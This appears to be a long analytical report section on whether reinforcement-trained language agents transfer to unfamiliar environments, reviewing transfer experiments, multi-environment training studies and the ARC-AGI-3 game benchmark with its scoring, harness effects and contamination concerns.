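Liu and colleagues identified two properties of a training environment that go with smaller losses elsewhere: how much text the agent has to read at each step, and how long its plans have to be. They measured the amount of text by the average number of characters in an observation. To measure plan length, they ran their second starting model 128 times in each environment and averaged the number of steps, counting each failed run as 50. The last column of the table is the average change in the other three environments, calculated from their success rates for that model.

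| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average steps | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

SciWorld and Sokoban have rich observations and long runs, WebShop has rich observations and short runs, and ALFWorld has sparse observations and long runs. The pattern fits, but with four environments and two properties, many other explanations would too. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

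The step count is also a doubtful measure of planning. The starting model solved only about 14% of Sokoban puzzles. If it did equally well in the 128 runs, failed runs account for 43 of the 44 steps in the average, and successful runs took about seven steps each. The same calculation gives about 13 steps per successful run in ALFWorld. The average therefore mostly reflects how often the model failed, and a high average doesn't establish that the task requires a long plan.

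Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered the model's success rate on SciWorld tasks from 18.0% to 13.0%, while training on ALFWorld lowered it to 10.0%. The larger drop after ALFWorld training is surprising because ALFWorld, like SciWorld, involves moving through rooms and handling objects.

The Sokoban agent had also learned less, gaining 36 points on Sokoban while the ALFWorld agent gained 61 on ALFWorld. To check whether this explained the difference, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain was 68 points. Its SciWorld score then fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's, so its surprising advantage there disappeared. Its WebShop score stayed higher than the ALFWorld agent's, at 36.9% against 30.5%. The amount learned therefore seems to explain only some of the losses.

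### Irrelevant text as domain randomisation

The length of an observation is easy to change, so Liu and colleagues tested its effect directly. In half of the training runs, they added text irrelevant to the goal, such as a remark that the wall is blue, and kept the actions, rules and reward the same. This is domain randomisation applied to the observation, with irrelevant text serving the same purpose as random textures in a robot's camera images.

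The table shows the average change from the starting model in the environments where the agent had not trained, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Trained in | Ordinary observations | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | −8.9 | −6.0 |
| | WebShop | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| | Sokoban | −12.4 | −7.1 |
| Second | ALFWorld | −6.7 | −5.5 |
| | WebShop | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| | Sokoban | −3.7 | −2.5 |

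The average loss shrank in all six cases, and over the 15 individual scores it fell from 6.8 points to 4.0. Performance in the training environment changed by at most four points in either direction. Only one of the 15 scores ended above that of the starting model, which was ALFWorld after WebShop training, at 25.8% against 21.9%. The method therefore mostly limits the damage from narrow training. (Liu and colleagues print relative improvements of 33% to 43% for the first starting model, but their formula and success rates give 20% to 30%.)

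The experiment shows that irrelevant text helps, and they take this as causal evidence that rich observations help. But naturally long observations, such as SciWorld's, consist largely of information the agent may need, and the experiment didn't vary the amount of such information. In addition, one of their suggested additions is a random WebShop page, displayed on a monitor in the simulated house. An agent that trains with such pages has already seen part of what it will see in WebShop, so its later WebShop score is not a clean test of how it handles an unfamiliar environment.

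### Earlier imitation and step-by-step reasoning

The second starting model's SFT covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld but not Sokoban. It retained its skills in those three environments better during later RL. When training moved to Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% for the first model, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the second. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples in the SFT data were the model's own attempts, including failures, so exposure to an environment may help to preserve a skill even without expert examples.

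After WebShop training, the first model's Sokoban score barely changed (12.5% before and 12.8% after), while the second model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The pattern was similar after ALFWorld training. The differences are a few points in one environment that SFT did not cover, but they suggest that SFT can protect the skills it covers while leaving others more likely to degrade.

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave their actions without first writing out their reasoning. This sometimes raised success in the environment where an agent was trained. The second model's Sokoban agent, for example, reached about 75% instead of 50%. In other environments it usually lowered success, as it did in 13 of the 17 scores that can be compared. The worst case was the second model trained in ALFWorld, which succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

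A plausible explanation is that an agent without written reasoning learns to link familiar screens directly to familiar commands, which doesn't help on a new screen. But the comparison lacks a score for the starting models without reasoning. Those models may already have been much worse at WebShop when they had to answer immediately, so RL may not have caused the whole drop.

### Training on many environments at once

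Each agent in the two transfer matrices learned from a single environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that adding tasks within one environment can't fix this, because the rules stay the same. It proposes maximising the average return over a distribution of environments. This is the objective J of domain randomisation, with whole environments in place of friction values.

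Several groups have trained agents in software-generated environments and tested them on benchmarks from outside the generator. *Agent World Model* (2026) builds environments from code and databases, each with its own tools. Training on 10 of them made the model much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfitted. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came by 500 environments. About half of the average gain came from the web-search test, where success rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

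These gains are far larger than the 3.4 points in Xi and colleagues' matrix, but the shift is probably smaller. The outside tests have new domains and tools, but they involve calling tools, as the training environments do. *Agent World Model* gives every environment the same standard interface, MCP, which one of its test benchmarks, MCP-Universe, also uses.

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes knowing how to solve a task from being able to act through a particular harness, the software that sets the model's instructions, action format and feedback. Training with one harness sometimes made performance collapse with another, even though the model's knowledge of the tasks had improved. On a tool-use test, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.5% after learning about the tasks through other harnesses, 32.5% after rehearsal alone, and 58.8% after both. A low score in a new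 environment may therefore mean that the agent has the right knowledge but can't express it in the required form.

Training in more environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 image-based environments and trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results in environments not used in training. Single-turn tasks need one answer and are scored by success rate, while multi-turn tasks need a series of actions and are scored by a normalised return.

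| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| The full training pool | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| The same 30, with a curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

Zhu and colleagues chose environments by ability. They had a language model break recorded attempts into small skills, such as identifying the target's position. They then added environments one at a time, favouring those that covered new skills and penalising those similar to environments already in the set. They also penalised conflict, where the update that improves the model in one environment points away from the update that improves it in another. Without the conflict penalty, the 4B model's multi-turn score fell from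 12.2 to 6.8, below that of the untrained model. The curriculum first gave the model written descriptions of the images and rules, then gradually removed them.

Zhu and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so a larger pool meant less practice in each environment, and they acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough. Images also made the problem worse. With images, one model trained on a mixture scored 43.2, against 48.4 for separate specialists. When they replaced the images with text, the mixture-trained model scored 69.5, against 70.4 for the specialists. This may be why text-based tool environments have scaled more smoothly.

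Broad agent training can also reduce a model's performance outside agent tasks. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on five agent tasks together. The models improved at mathematics but got worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

Agents can learn useful skills in generated environments that don't look real. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds that a program wrote from fixed rules, and the agents became better at searching for real information. Agents trained on real Wikipedia pages still did better on questions about Wikipedia. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training across many domains and randomising the environments with several kinds of noise, which increased gradually. The developers report much better performance under imperfect conditions.

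Most of these studies use small models. In *Witness* (2026), Ning, Liu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger one, with 27 billion parameters, on 22 puzzle games. In each game, the agent draws a path across a grid and has to infer from its rejected attempts which hidden rule the path must obey. They tested the model on 17 games whose rules did not appear in training. The controls and display stayed the same, but the new rules make each test game a new task family by this report's definition.

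The model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 means solving the first five levels as efficiently as the human players did. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67, but still failed more than 90% of them. It also improved on separate validation games, both those whose rules combined familiar elements in a new way and those with new elements. A 9-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the same training, even on the training games, so its failure on new games is weak evidence about transfer.

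Ning and colleagues then tested the 27B model on four outside benchmarks of reasoning about hidden rules, none of which used grid puzzles. Its average score was 4.1 points higher than before training (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The clearest gains were in deciphering invented codes (4.8 points) and in choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses (2.3 points). This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether practice with hidden rules caused the improvement or whether RL on other puzzles would have done as much.

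## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Ning and colleagues knew which puzzle games their model had trained on, so they could pick test games with different rules. Only the developer knows what a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained on, but outsiders can still test how it copes with unfamiliar tasks by inventing new ones and keeping them secret. They give no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. They then compare it with people who are also new to the tasks, which shows how much trial and error the tasks should take.

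François Chollet published a test of this kind, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he later co-founded, followed it with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Both consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's next test, which replaces the puzzles with games and so tests agents.

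### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on single cells. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. It has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

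The designers wrote each game by hand and let it rely only on very basic knowledge: objects persist, things fall and bounce, shapes have an inside and an outside, and some objects pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also required that random play win no more than once in 10,000 tries on any level except tutorial levels.

To check that two games differed enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This test is lenient because, when the two solutions are equally long, it excludes only near-duplicates. For example, if each game has a 100-line solution and the two solutions share 80 lines, a joint program needs 120 lines. That is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games pass.

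The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps a further 55 for a competition with tighter security. The private games were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

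### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. For level l of a game with n levels, the score S_l and the game's score E are

$$S_l=\min\Big(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^2,\qquad E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

where a_l is the agent's number of actions and h_l is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. E also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

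Suppose people need 10, 20 and 20 actions for the first three levels of a five-level game. An agent finishes them in 10, 40 and 25 actions and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64. The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64 = 3.42, and the weights of the five levels add up to 15, so the agent scores 22.8% for the game. If it had matched people on the first three levels, it would have scored 40%.

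Low scores are hard to interpret on this scale. An agent that finishes only the first level of every such game, using four times as many actions as people do, scores about 0.4%. Squaring the ratio also makes improvements look larger, because an agent that halves its number of actions on a level can quadruple its score there.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, whereas the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

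### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch results with figures from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its running list, *Results*. The harness, the software around the model, determines what the model can remember between moves.

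| Model | Month in 2026 | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7 | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1 | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.0 | Not stated |

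When ARC Prize announced a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, it also changed the standard harness's prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. GPT-6's score in the running list, 99.95%, matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% may also come from the Provider Adapter harness.

Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

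Progress has been uneven across developers. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples and still be bad at finding out how a game works.

### How much of a low score is lost memory

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again without its earlier plans and conclusions. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history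 could hold at most about 42 frames, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 actions.

OpenAI then ran the model in a setup that kept its private reasoning and summarised older history instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so we don't know which mattered more.

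The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's replies. The foundation defended a uniform set-up as the fair way to compare models. Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of it. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

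The claim in that headline is also doubtful because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its improved score would probably have been lower on the semi-private games too.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting two results for Astra, one with the Standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games in per cent.

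| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrects The Next Web's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

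In the standard column, the no-reasoning setting did better than the low-reasoning setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize's policy is to test each setting only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, particularly the small ones in the adapter column.

Memory can't explain every failure at launch. A team at Duke University used three public games as examples to build a harness that let a model run Python code to search its own history. On two games outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 with the harness went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one but stayed at 0% on the other. The harness transferred to one of the two, so the result is more mixed than the foundation's conclusion that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

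### What the models do while they play

The effect of memory is evidence of test-time adaptation. Astra loses between 36 and 80 points, depending on the reasoning effort, when the harness discards its reasoning. It would lose little if it had stored the solutions to these games in its weights during training, so much of its success must come from what it works out during play.

Astra's notes also support this. It recorded each game in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its planned moves, such as which mechanism to extend and by how much. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what it saw. That last program can reveal that the assumed rules are wrong, a safeguard that the agent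 in the guessing game lacked.

AdA also worked out hidden rules during play, but its developers knew that its tests came from the same generator as its training tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely Astra's training resembled these games.

### When training makes a secret test familiar

According to the foundation's own account of its earlier tests, keeping test puzzles secret prevents a developer from training on them, but not from training on millions of similar ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With enough repetition, this *dense sampling* covers the space of possible puzzles so closely that a secret puzzle is likely to resemble something in the training data. A test meant to contain new task families then contains mostly new draws from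 familiar ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, whose files represent colours by numbers. The prompt didn't name the test or explain the numbers, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had clearly learned the format in training. However, it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles and the many discussions of them, so the result doesn't show that it had trained on millions of generated puzzles.

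Other results show how much training on the format can raise scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3, an OpenAI model trained on the public training puzzles, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, whereas GPT-4o had reached only 5% earlier in 2024. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require broad ability.

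The foundation concludes more generally that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and answers can be checked automatically. It says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by domain knowledge. This seems too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know. The claim about models is easier to defend, and it fits the results for tool-using agents, which mostly learned to handle the kinds of failure included in their training.

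ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against dense sampling, because its private games differ from the public ones and no public generator produces them. But the format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and developers can build similar games. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official list. It can inspect a harness for knowledge of the games, but not the training data of a commercial model.

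Testing a commercial model also carries some risk of leakage, because the semi-private games must be sent to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to retain the games, and it monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. This gap may be hard to interpret, because the April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

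### What a second set of games adds

Outsiders have examined the question most closely for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and has not explained its improvement. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning. Training on similar games is another plausible cause, and both may have contributed.

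Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Ning and colleagues, offers a partial check, because developers have less reason to prepare for a little-known test. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern is consistent with training on genre-specific data.

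Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve more broadly on Witness, but by much less. Opus 5 probably became better at unfamiliar games in general and improved even more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but two collections of games are not enough to measure the two effects separately.

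### Familiar kinds of game and unfamiliar rules

Both readings of the high scores can be true. Training on similar games can't reveal which rule a secret game uses, but it can reduce the number of rules worth considering. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each well-chosen action eliminates half of those that remain. A model needs ten actions to find the rule, or three if training has already narrowed the possibilities to eight. It adapts during the game in both cases, but has much less to learn in the second.

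This complicates the comparison with people. The human testers had never seen ARC-AGI-3, whereas a model released in September may have trained on thousands of games like it. Astra could have used few actions because it infers better, because it had more practice, or both. Its developer could help settle this by disclosing how many similar games the model trained on, or by testing a version trained without them.

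Each game is a new task family, but all the games share a grid, a small set of controls and a sequence of levels. An agent that can read one game's screen can read them all, so the test shows little about how an agent would handle a new interface. The agent that trained in BabyAI and then did badly in WebShop faced a different screen and different commands as well as a different task. ARC Prize acknowledges that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, and says that Astra's result does not make it a general intelligence. Every game can be won, so the test also does not show whether an agent would recognise an impossible task, which the tool-using agents in Lv and colleagues' study often failed to do.
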